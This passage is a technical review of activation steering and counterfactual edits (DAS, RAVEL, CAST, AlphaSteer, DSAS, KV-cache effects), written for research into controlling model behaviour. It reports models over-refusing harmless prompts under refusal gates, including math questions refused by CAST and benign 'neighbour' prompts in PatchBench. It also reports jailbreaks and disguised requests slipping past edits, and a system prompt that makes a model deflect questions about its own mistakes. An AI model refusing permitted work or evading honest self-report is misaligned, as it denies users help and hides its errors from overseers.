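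On Gemma, OPIUM did almost as badly on the held-out SALAD-Bench requests as on the other requests, so its high compliance reflects weak protection overall rather than a failure to generalise. On Llama it protected both kinds of request. Yu and colleagues used a weight of 15 throughout, whereas Aravindan and colleagues advise tuning the settings for each model, so tuning OPIUM for Gemma might improve its results there.

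Other experiments tested conditions less like the preservation set, and the protection was only partial. Wollschläger and colleagues trained on everyday instructions, which also reduced the loss on TruthfulQA, but about 60% of that loss remained. KL-then-steer also helped with a vector that had a different purpose. When Stickland and colleagues added a vector against sycophancy, their trained model chose the user's suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model with the same vector. It was also right more often, at 41% compared with 37%.

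Disguised requests are harder to handle, since Goyal and Daumé's edits failed on them even when the data included harmful requests. STR's good results don't contradict this, because the three unseen datasets in its experiment contain new harmful requests without those disguises.

Designers also do not always want protection to spread. KL-then-steer works only because what the model learned on ordinary conversations did not carry over to jailbreaks. If it had, the caution vector would have stopped working on the attacks it was meant to prevent. The edit might therefore have little effect on a jailbreak that closely resembles an ordinary conversation, because the jailbreak would get the protection intended for harmless prompts.

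## Training an edit on counterfactual examples

Preservation and target losses usually use prompts from different datasets, so training may never include a case in which the target should change while something closely related stays fixed. Counterfactual training creates such cases by inserting part of one input's activation into the model's run on another input. It then trains the edit on the answer that would be correct if only one property had changed.

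### What a pair of inputs shows

A counterfactual pair might be two biographies of a Florida lawyer that are identical except that one is about a man and the other about a woman. The difference between their activations shows what an edit to gender should change. Both biographies give the same profession and state, so the pair also shows what the edit should preserve.

A difference of means over unmatched biographies lacks this second kind of information, so it also picks up properties correlated with gender, such as working in health care. Pairing each woman with a man in the same profession prevents this, but only for the matched properties. If the women are younger than the men, the vector will still contain some of the age difference.

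If two inputs differ only in gender, copying the whole activation from one to the other gives the right answer, so training on such pairs doesn't penalise an edit that changes too much. The training data therefore also needs pairs that differ in several properties, each labelled with the correct answer when only one property is copied. For example, if the edit copies gender from a run on a female nurse in Ohio into a run on a male lawyer in Florida, the model should answer as if the input described a female lawyer in Florida.

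The copying step is called an interchange intervention. The model processes a source input and a base input. Partway through the base run, the intervention replaces part of the activation with the same part from the source run, and the model then finishes the base run.

### Distributed alignment search

The difficulty is choosing which part to swap, because a property seldom has entries of the activation to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes

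h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1), which gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94) and the answer "false", and let the source be (1, 1), which gives (0.60, 1.28). If the base took only its first input from the source, it would become (1, 1) and the answer should be "true". Swapping h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The swap fails because both inputs contribute to h₁.

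Rotating the activation by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ as separate coordinates. Swapping x₁ and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation by gradient descent. In practice it needs only the k directions to be swapped. If these are the rows of a matrix W, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, the edit is

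h' = h_base + WᵀW(h_source − h_base)

The edit gives the activation the source's readings along the k directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. Training runs as follows:

1. Write a simple program for the task, with a named variable for each property of interest.
2. Choose a base and a source. Run the program on the base with one variable set to the value it has for the source, and record the answer.
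3. Make the corresponding swap in the model. The loss is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded answer.
4. Adjust W to lower the loss, keeping the model's weights fixed.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the program's answer.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The program has one variable for each pair. DAS was 100% accurate on its training swaps, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons.

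A swap can score perfectly and still move more than the named variable. In a second experiment, a BERT model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". DAS found a subspace that appeared to hold the relation between the two differing words, and swapping it gave the right label every time. But the researchers could split most of its effect into two parts that held the identities of the words. The swap had therefore carried over both words along with their relation, which couldn't be detected from the labels.

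A search over enough directions can also find swaps that control the output of a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. The swaps had no systematic effect in small networks, but their accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Researchers therefore need to test a learned swap on inputs not used in the search.

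### Changing one attribute of a city

The DAS loss rewards the right change but doesn't check the properties that should stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests both whether an edit makes the right change and whether it preserves the other properties. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each. They used it on Llama 2 7B, keeping only entities and prompts that the model handled well.

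Suppose an edit should change a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French", even though the Tokyo activation could also supply "Japanese". In the multi-task version of DAS, each requirement becomes a loss:

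L_cause = −ln P(Asia | continent question, after the swap)

L_iso = −ln P(French | language question, after the swap)

The total loss in multi-task DAS is L_cause plus the average of L_iso over all the other attributes. Suppose that language is the only other attribute and that there are two candidate subspaces. The first gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9 and "French" a probability of 0.3, while the second gives "Asia" 0.7 and "French" 0.9. Ordinary DAS selects the first because its L_cause is lower (0.11 against 0.36), but multi-task DAS selects the second because its total loss is lower (0.46 against 1.31).

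The table gives results for cities not in the training data. "Changed" is the percentage of swaps that gave the target attribute its new value, and "kept" is the percentage that left the other attributes unchanged.

| Target attribute | DAS: changed | DAS: kept | Multi-task: changed | Multi-task: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
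| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |
| Average | 73.0 | 51.3 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The extra loss removed about four fifths of the unwanted changes but also removed about a fifth of the wanted ones. That is a good trade-off for someone who cares mainly about drift, but the edit now works on only slightly more than half of the questions it should change.

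RAVEL's main score is the average of the two percentages. Over all five kinds of entity, multi-task training raised it from 56.5 to 60.1 on unseen entities and from 57.3 to 65.6 on unseen prompt wordings. These gains look smaller next to an edit that does nothing, which would score close to 50 because it would keep almost every attribute and change almost none. On verbs, multi-task DAS did almost nothing. It changed the past tense of 1.2% of unseen verbs, compared with 92.0% for ordinary DAS, and kept 88.4% of other attributes, compared with 11.9%. A past tense usually contains most of the verb, so it may be impossible to change it and keep the verb's pronunciation and definition. Researchers should report both percentages, because the average hides this kind of failure.

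Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried, whereas language and continent could be separated. The agreement between methods suggests that the model itself links the attributes in the hard pairs, although all the methods edited activations only at the last token of the entity's name.

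The preservation loss can also require an impossible combination of attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so an edit that moves Paris to Japan and keeps its other attributes must produce a Japanese city in Europe. Similarly, ordinary DAS changed the time zone in 62% of cases when it edited the continent, but many time-zone names begin with the continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". As with gender and profession, the designer has to decide which of these changes count as drift, because the edit is trained to match the labels.

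### Replacing the labels and the source

Writing a program that gives every counterfactual answer is laborious, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, replace the program with a list of possible answers and a rule for what the swap should do to them. The model supplies the rest. If q(x) is how the model divides its probability among the listed answers on input x, the target after a swap is

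τ = γ · q(source) + (1 − γ) · q(base)

Here γ is 1 when the base question is about the variable being swapped and 0 otherwise. Like the two RAVEL losses, the rule requires answers to change on relevant questions and stay the same on others. But here staying the same means matching the model's own answers, right or wrong, which is closer to what "drift" means.

Taking training targets from the model's own output clearly helped where the model was mistaken. Muratore and Mathis trained swaps on four-option science questions, using Gemma-2-2B. When the model had answered the source question wrongly, a swap trained on the model's own probabilities carried that answer over in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers. On RAVEL, however, the method did worse than DAS for every model and attribute tested. The model spreads its probability widely over RAVEL's long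 lists of answers, so its probabilities are poor training targets there.

Using varied sources mattered more than carefully matching each source to a base, at least for the one task and layer tested. On this multiple-choice task, shuffling which source went with which base lowered accuracy by 0.07 points when the targets came from the model and by 1.34 points when they were labelled answers. Drawing the sources from a less varied set lowered it by 5.6 points.

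In most of these experiments, the loss depends only on how probability is divided among the listed answers, so an edit could move probability to unlisted words without penalty. Muratore and Mathis also describe a version that keeps the listed answers' total probability at its original level, which would limit this drift.

A swap becomes an activation edit for everyday use only when it no longer needs a source prompt. One solution, used in *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), is to replace the source's activation with the average activation for the desired class, so that every edited activation gets the same readings in the learned subspace. Muratore and Mathis instead train a matrix G along with the subspace and compute the edit as

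h' = h + WᵀG[lo(requested) − lo(current)]

where lo turns a division of probability into log-odds. The edit is zero if the model already gives the requested answers, and it grows with the gap. On a multiple-choice task, 94.8% of requests for a particular option succeeded on unseen prompts. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% in a subspace from DAS and 83.9% in one made of the main directions of variation. Knowing where a variable sits thus gave no advantage for controlling it until the researchers trained for both at once.

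### Swaps that leave the natural range

A successful swap can still produce an activation that the model never computes for any real input. Suppose natural activations have two entries and fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first entry of the natural activation (1, 0) with the second entry of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin.

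Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is nearly universal. Swapping coordinates is certain to keep activations inside their natural range only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every value of the others. A range with no gaps or dents meets this condition only if it is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Correlated properties break the condition. For example, a swap that changes Paris's continent to Asia but leaves its country as France combines values that may never occur together.

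Such activations are common in practice. Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations by earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. They tested difference-of-means edits, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and swaps made with a version of DAS, introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), that also learns how many directions to swap. In all three cases, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

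An unnatural activation may do no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix M, adding any vector d with Md = 0 to h leaves the layer's result unchanged. Problems arise when later computation responds to the unnatural part, and they can be hard to see because the edit may still appear to work.

Suppose a network decides by the sign of

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and that h₁ and h₂ are equal for every natural input. They cancel, so natural decisions depend only on h₃ and h₄. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with a score of 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with a score of −1. Swapping h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose score is −1. The decision changes to the source's, as though the swap had found the right variable, yet neither of the entries on which natural decisions depend has changed. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained model, but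 their next example needs nothing so special.

### An edit that works through a silent unit

In this example, four numbers feed three units. Each unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces a negative value with zero:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural activations, with a mean of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The edit that should turn B into A adds the difference between the means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

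| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds in both cases. In case 2 it works through u₁, which is also active for a natural member of class A. In case 1 it works entirely through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. Grant and colleagues call this kind of route a hidden pathway. In case 1, someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the vector captures how the network recognises class A.

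As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of the natural class A activations. This silences u₃, and the network no longer chooses class A, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway caused the change. The check is weaker than it seems, because a point halfway between two natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, and the network doesn't assign that point to class A. The same check would also cancel the edit in case 2, where u₃ played no part.

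### The same edit in another context

A hidden pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a number c that comes from the context and a third class, C. The scores are now

- A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B: 0.25
- C: u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the class listed first. For case 1 of class B, the edit raises u₃ from 0 to 0.5, with the following results:

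| Context c | Scores for A, B, C without the edit | Answer | Scores for A, B, C with the edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.25, −0.5 | B | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | A |
| 1.0 | 0, 0.25, 0 | B | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | C |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | C | 0.25, 0.25, 1.0 | C |

The edit produces the intended answer when the context value c is 0.5, but when c is 1.0 it produces class C, which is neither the original answer nor the intended one. Without the edit, this input gives C only when c exceeds 1.25. The edit lowers that threshold to 0.75, and tests that keep c below 0.75 would miss this change.

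Hidden pathways could be one reason that edits which pass ordinary tests fail on disguised requests or irrelevant passages, although nobody has traced those failures to them. Researchers can't test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend varying the context and reporting how far edits move activations from the natural range.

They also sketch a more direct test, which finds the natural activations closest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part of the edit that lies off the surface. It then adds that part to many other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. If the output never changes, that part of the edit is probably harmless, but the reliability of this result depends on the range of activations tested.

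### The counterfactual latent loss

One way to lower the risk is to train the edit to produce activations close to natural ones. After a successful swap, the designer knows which value each variable should have, and can look for real inputs that have those values. The average of their activations is the counterfactual latent vector, h_CL. For an edit that moves London to Asia and keeps its language, h_CL could be the average over English-speaking cities in Asia. The loss pulls the edited activation towards it:

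L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h', h_CL)

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full objective is L_DAS + εL_CL, where ε sets how much weight is given to keeping the edited activations natural.

Grant and colleagues added this loss to the language-model experiment from *Interpretability at Scale*, which uses Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. For small values of ε, the edited activations moved closer to the natural ones and the swaps stayed as accurate as before. At least some of the departure from natural activations was therefore unnecessary for the intended effect. The dataset contained few inputs with the required combinations of values, so the researchers had to generate a suitable input for every training swap.

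Their other experiment used artificial activations with 18 entries, of which two carried information and 16 were noise. A small network sorted the activations into ten classes. They changed the loss so that it compared h' with h_CL only within the subspaces of the known variables, and used it without L_DAS. Along the two informative entries, the earth mover's distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. Swaps were over 99% accurate with either loss.

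The advantage appeared when the researchers learned the subspaces on one group of classes and applied them to another group with different spacing. Swaps trained with the counterfactual latent loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points higher for each 0.1 reduction in distance, and distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. This fits the idea that unnatural activations make an edit fragile. However, the runs used different losses, so the new loss might have improved transfer for some other reason. The result also comes from a toy problem, and nobody has shown the same benefit for a language model.

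The averaging can fail in the ReLU network. If class is the only listed variable, h_CL for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network doesn't assign this vector to class A, so a strong pull towards it would undo the edit. Listing the case as a second variable would solve this, since each average would then be a real activation. The designer therefore has to know every variable that matters and label it in the data, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for flattery or caution.

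Real examples also carry correlations. English-speaking cities in Asia differ from London in climate and history as well as continent, and the loss trains the edit to reproduce all of these differences. Avitan and colleagues found that biographies edited from female to male tended to gain words associated with professions. An edit trained towards an average over men's biographies would presumably do the same. This is the same conflict as the one between the Σ and Σ⁻¹ penalties, because a more natural edited activation also follows more closely the correlations that the designer may want to resist. Some edits have no natural example at all, such as one that puts Paris in Asia but keeps it in France.

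Grant and colleagues stress that a small distance does not rule out a hidden pathway either. In their ReLU network, both natural members of class A lie exactly at the threshold of u₃, so lowering h₄ by any amount switches the unit on. The loss makes activating a hidden pathway less likely but does not prevent it, and it penalises harmless departures as much as harmful ones.

### From single answers to free text

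Applications from 2026 mostly measure answers that are one or two words long. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses DAS on pairs of minimally different sentences and scores the probabilities of two labels. *What's in a Name?* (2026) learns a single direction that can increase or decrease how much OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relies on parts of drug names, but measures the effect on multiple-choice questions. *The Geometry of Metaphor* trains its swap on whether the model answers "metaphor" or "literal".

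Trained edits can work poorly even when the generated text has one correct answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained swaps of the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic and checked the model's written answers. On 64 unseen pairs, the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another, although each swap replaced about half of the activation's dimensions.

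Free text is harder to train on because the loss needs a known answer. After a swap, the right answer to "Paris is in the continent of" is one word, but a biography could become a woman's biography in many acceptable ways. A counterfactual text can't be the label, because generating it would require the finished edit. Muratore and Mathis cite a 2026 method by Yuntai Bao and colleagues that uses interchange interventions for steering, so researchers have begun to combine the two. But none of the experiments described here shows that a swap trained on counterfactual examples can change one property of open-ended text and keep the others.

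## Choosing where, when and how strongly to apply an edit

A designer with a steering vector must still choose which activations to change, on which inputs, and by how much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) show how much these choices matter in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to deflect questions about its own mistakes, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100. Adding an honesty vector to every token at layer 26 raised the score to 75. The same vector at the same layer and strength raised it only to 38 when they did not change the prompt tokens.

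### Layers and token positions

Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers. Honesty peaked around layer 26, and edits at very early and very late layers worked poorly. A compassion vector worked best at layer 29, but beyond layer 30 high strengths made the text much less coherent. On Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer for honesty was near the middle of the model instead of a third of the way up. Each new model therefore needs its own search, which should record drift as well as the target effect because a layer that works well can be close to one that does harm.

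*Steering at the Source* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why some layers work much better than others. The direction of vectors that control a model's persona changed rapidly at one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model, 14 in a Llama model) and stayed almost constant afterwards. Editing at that layer had a much stronger effect, perhaps because the model forms the persona there.

Editing the prompt tokens matters because every later token takes information from them through attention. In the honesty test, the prompt also contained the instruction that the edit was meant to counteract. Leaving the prompt unedited raised coherence slightly, from 89 to 91 out of 100, but removed most of the target effect. In the compassion test, less of the effect was lost, with the score falling from 78 to 62, and coherence rose from 87 to 93.

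### Editing fewer numbers

An edit to the residual stream acts on the summed output of every earlier layer. *Steering at the Source* argues that much of that output is unrelated to the target persona, and recommends editing only the attention heads that produce the persona.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and edit single entries. Attention and MLP steps both multiply vectors by weight matrices. If W is such a matrix and x its input, then

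Wx = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Raising xᵢ by δ adds δWᵢ to the result and changes nothing else. Feng and colleagues argue that each column favours its own set of output words, so an edit to the whole vector promotes useful and harmful words together. They tested this on yes/no questions with Llama-2-7B chat, which got 70.5% right without an edit. Two methods that edit whole attention heads reached 71.6% and 73.7%. Changing one entry of one head reached 74.5%, while other entries of the same head lowered accuracy. But they had sampled 32 of that head's 128 entries, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck.

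Their method, AUSteer, chooses the entries as follows:

1. Run the model on pairs of good and bad answers. For each entry, find the share of pairs in which it is higher for the good answer, and the share in which it is lower.
2. Rank the entries by the larger of the two shares, r, and keep at most 100 from the whole model.
3. Multiply each chosen entry by 1 + αr if it is usually higher for good answers, and by 1 − αr if it is usually lower.

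An entry that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs has r = 0.9. With α = 0.5, the factor is 1.45, so a value of 2.0 becomes 2.9. But a value of −2.0 becomes −2.9, which moves it away from the good answers. Multiplication therefore suits entries that are usually positive.

On five reasoning and mathematics tasks, AUSteer raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy from 78.2% to 84.0%. A difference-of-means edit to 3,584 entries reached 81.1%. AUSteer with randomly chosen entries reached 79.1%, so its method of selecting entries helps.

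However, these gains are on the target tasks, and editing fewer numbers does not guarantee less drift. Changing one entry by 5 moves an activation as far as changing 100 entries by 0.5 each. Feng and colleagues' main tests don't measure behaviours outside the target, so it is still a conjecture that editing single entries limits drift.

### Gates on prompts

A gate is a rule that decides for each prompt or token whether, or how strongly, to apply the edit. (AlphaSteer's null-space constraint acts as an implicit gate, since the edit nearly vanishes on harmless prompts.) Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a prompt gate called CAST, which later papers often use as a baseline. Besides the steering vector v, it needs a condition vector c that separates, say, harmful prompts from harmless ones. The rule is

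h' = h + f·αv, with f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

where proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity, and θ is the threshold. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 turns the edit on. The activation (−3, 4) gives the same 0.6. The formula, which leaves out a squashing function that Lee and colleagues add in practice, measures how much of an activation lies along c but not in which direction.

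Depending on the layer, the gate may fire when the similarity is above the threshold or when it is below. Lee and colleagues search for the combination of layer, threshold and direction with the highest F1 score on training prompts. F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct firings, FP the number of mistaken firings and FN the number of prompts on which the gate should have fired but didn't. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate checks layer 7 and fires when the similarity is below 0.048. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the official software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt.

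The table gives the percentage of prompts that three models refused without an edit and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: no edit | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no edit | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

These are good results, but the harmless test prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless examples used to set up the gate. The gate can fail completely on less familiar prompts. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to mathematics questions, every model they tested scored 0% on two benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the questions fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them. A gate that fires when the similarity is low will fire on any prompt that lacks the component along c, which may explain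 these refusals.

### When few prompts need the edit

Suppose 1% of prompts need an edit, and a gate applies it to 95% of those prompts and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, the gate applies the edit to 95 of the 100 that need it and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. Average drift on the prompts that don't need the edit falls to 2% of its ungated value, but 198 of the 293 applications, or 68%, are mistakes.

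The 2% figure assumes that the edit would disturb the 198 prompts as much as any others. If it disturbs them three times as much as average, perhaps because they resemble the target, the figure is 6%. In either case, an on/off gate makes drift less frequent but no smaller when it occurs. Someone whose harmless question triggers a refusal edit gets the edit at full strength. The average combines frequency and size, so researchers should report how often a gate fires by mistake and, separately, how much drift follows when it does.

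Choosing the threshold on balanced data makes the problem worse. Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which is convenient for finding c but unlike most real traffic. The table compares the gate above with a stricter one.

| | Catches 95%, fires on 2% of the rest | Catches 80%, fires on 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| F1 when half of the prompts need the edit | 0.96 | 0.89 |
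| F1 when 1% need it | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Share of firings that are mistaken when 1% need it | 68% | 11% |

A search on balanced data would choose the first gate, although the second has far fewer false alarms in use. However, the second gate misses 20 of the 100 prompts that need the edit, compared with 5 for the first. Which gate is better depends on how harmful a missed prompt is compared with a mistaken edit, and F1 doesn't take that into account.

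### Harmless prompts close to the target

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested the harmless prompts that a refusal gate is most likely to get wrong. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request and 10 similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the form of the request but asked for something harmless, and the other five reused its alarming words in a harmless question.

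The table gives results for two of the models, as percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AdaSteer scales the edit by an estimate of how harmful the prompt is.

| | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: neighbours answered | Llama 8B: MMLU | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: neighbours answered | Gemma 4B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
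| Refusal vector everywhere | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |

With CAST, the share of harmless neighbours that the models answered fell by 26 and 22 percentage points, while MMLU fell by at most half a point. Checking only MMLU would have made the edit look nearly free of drift. With AlphaSteer, Gemma still answered almost all the neighbours but lost 10 points on MMLU, so both tests are needed.

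The adaptive methods still did much better than adding the refusal vector everywhere. On Gemma, AdaSteer and the plain vector refused nearly the same number of harmful requests, so their side effects can be compared fairly. AdaSteer answered three times as many of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Gates on tokens

A prompt gate treats a whole input alike, even if only one sentence of it needs the edit. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* instead sets the strength separately for every token. Its method, DSAS, works with any edit T:

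h' = h + g(h)·[T(h) − h], with g(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·h − b))

The vector θ and the number b are learned separately for each layer, and the gate g lies between 0 and 1. If T adds αv, a token with g = 0.9 gets 0.9αv and one with g = 0.03 gets almost nothing, so the gate can weaken an edit as well as make it less frequent. For the main experiments, the researchers trained g to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones, using each sentence's average activation because the individual tokens had no labels. A gate that fails to learn this distinction gives about 0.5 for every token, which is roughly equivalent to applying the edit everywhere at half strength.

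They also trained the gate and the edit together. When the loss covered only the target behaviour, g settled near 1 for every token, because lower values did not reduce the loss. The gate became selective only when they added a penalty on changes to harmless sentences.

The next table shows how much each method reduced toxic continuations within fixed limits on drift. Perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and the MMLU score could fall by at most 3% of its original value.

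| Toxic continuations (%) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding the gate to the same edit improved the result on all three models. The comparison with CAST is harder to interpret, because methods held to the same drift limit can still drift by different amounts. On Gemma, CAST left MMLU and perplexity almost unchanged, so it stayed far below the limit. The limit also covers only those two general measures, which PatchBench shows can miss harm close to the target.

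Herbster and colleagues use a sharp boundary in place of a smooth gate. They train a linear classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers, which supplies a direction v̂ of length one and a boundary m. If a token's reading ρ = h·v̂ is at or above m, nothing changes. Below m, their first method moves the reading to a fixed target s, and their second reflects it across the boundary:

- Target projection: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂
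- Mirror projection: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

With m = 2, s = 5 and α = 1, three tokens change as follows:

| Reading before the edit | Adding 3 to every token | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The middle row explains the main result. On Llama, tokens from ordinary questions often had readings close to or below the honesty boundary. Target projection moved these tokens a long way, while mirror projection barely moved them. A judge then compared the edited and original models' answers to ordinary instructions. The edited model won about 42% of the time with mirror projection and about 9% with each of the other two methods, where 50% would mean no loss.

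Mirror projection also had the weakest target effect, with an honesty score of 62, compared with 75 for constant addition and 77 for target projection. For each method, Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the highest honesty that kept coherence above 90% of its normal level. Some of mirror projection's advantage in drift may therefore come from its weaker effect on honesty. The compassion scores were closer, at 71 for mirror projection, 78 for constant addition and 75 for target projection, and both selective methods preserved general ability.

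### Edits that outlast the moment

To avoid repeating work, a language model stores the keys of earlier tokens in a KV cache, along with their values, which are the information that attention copies from them. After an edit at one layer, the model computes the token's keys and values in later layers from edited activations and stores those. In a later layer, an attention head's output is

Σⱼ aⱼW_V hⱼ

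where aⱼ is the attention on earlier token j and W_V turns its activation into a value. Suppose the edit has moved some of those activations by αv. If the attention weights stay the same, the output shifts by αW_V v times the total attention on the edited tokens. If 300 of 1,000 earlier tokens carry the edit and the head attends to all of them equally, 30% of the shift remains after someone switches the edit off. Restoring the original model in mid-conversation therefore requires recomputing the cache, and even then the text that the edited model wrote is still there.

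In a small test reported in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona and changed only the stored keys and values of the model's own past turns, by about 15% at 16 layers. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it, although the conversation text was the same. The test covered only one conversation and one question.

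*Improving Activation Steering*, a web page about the 2026 paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*, uses the term KV-cache contamination for the harm caused when a model keeps reusing edited states. A local change then makes the model's output less and less coherent over successive turns. To address this, the paper proposes a gated edit inside attention instead of an edit to the residual stream.

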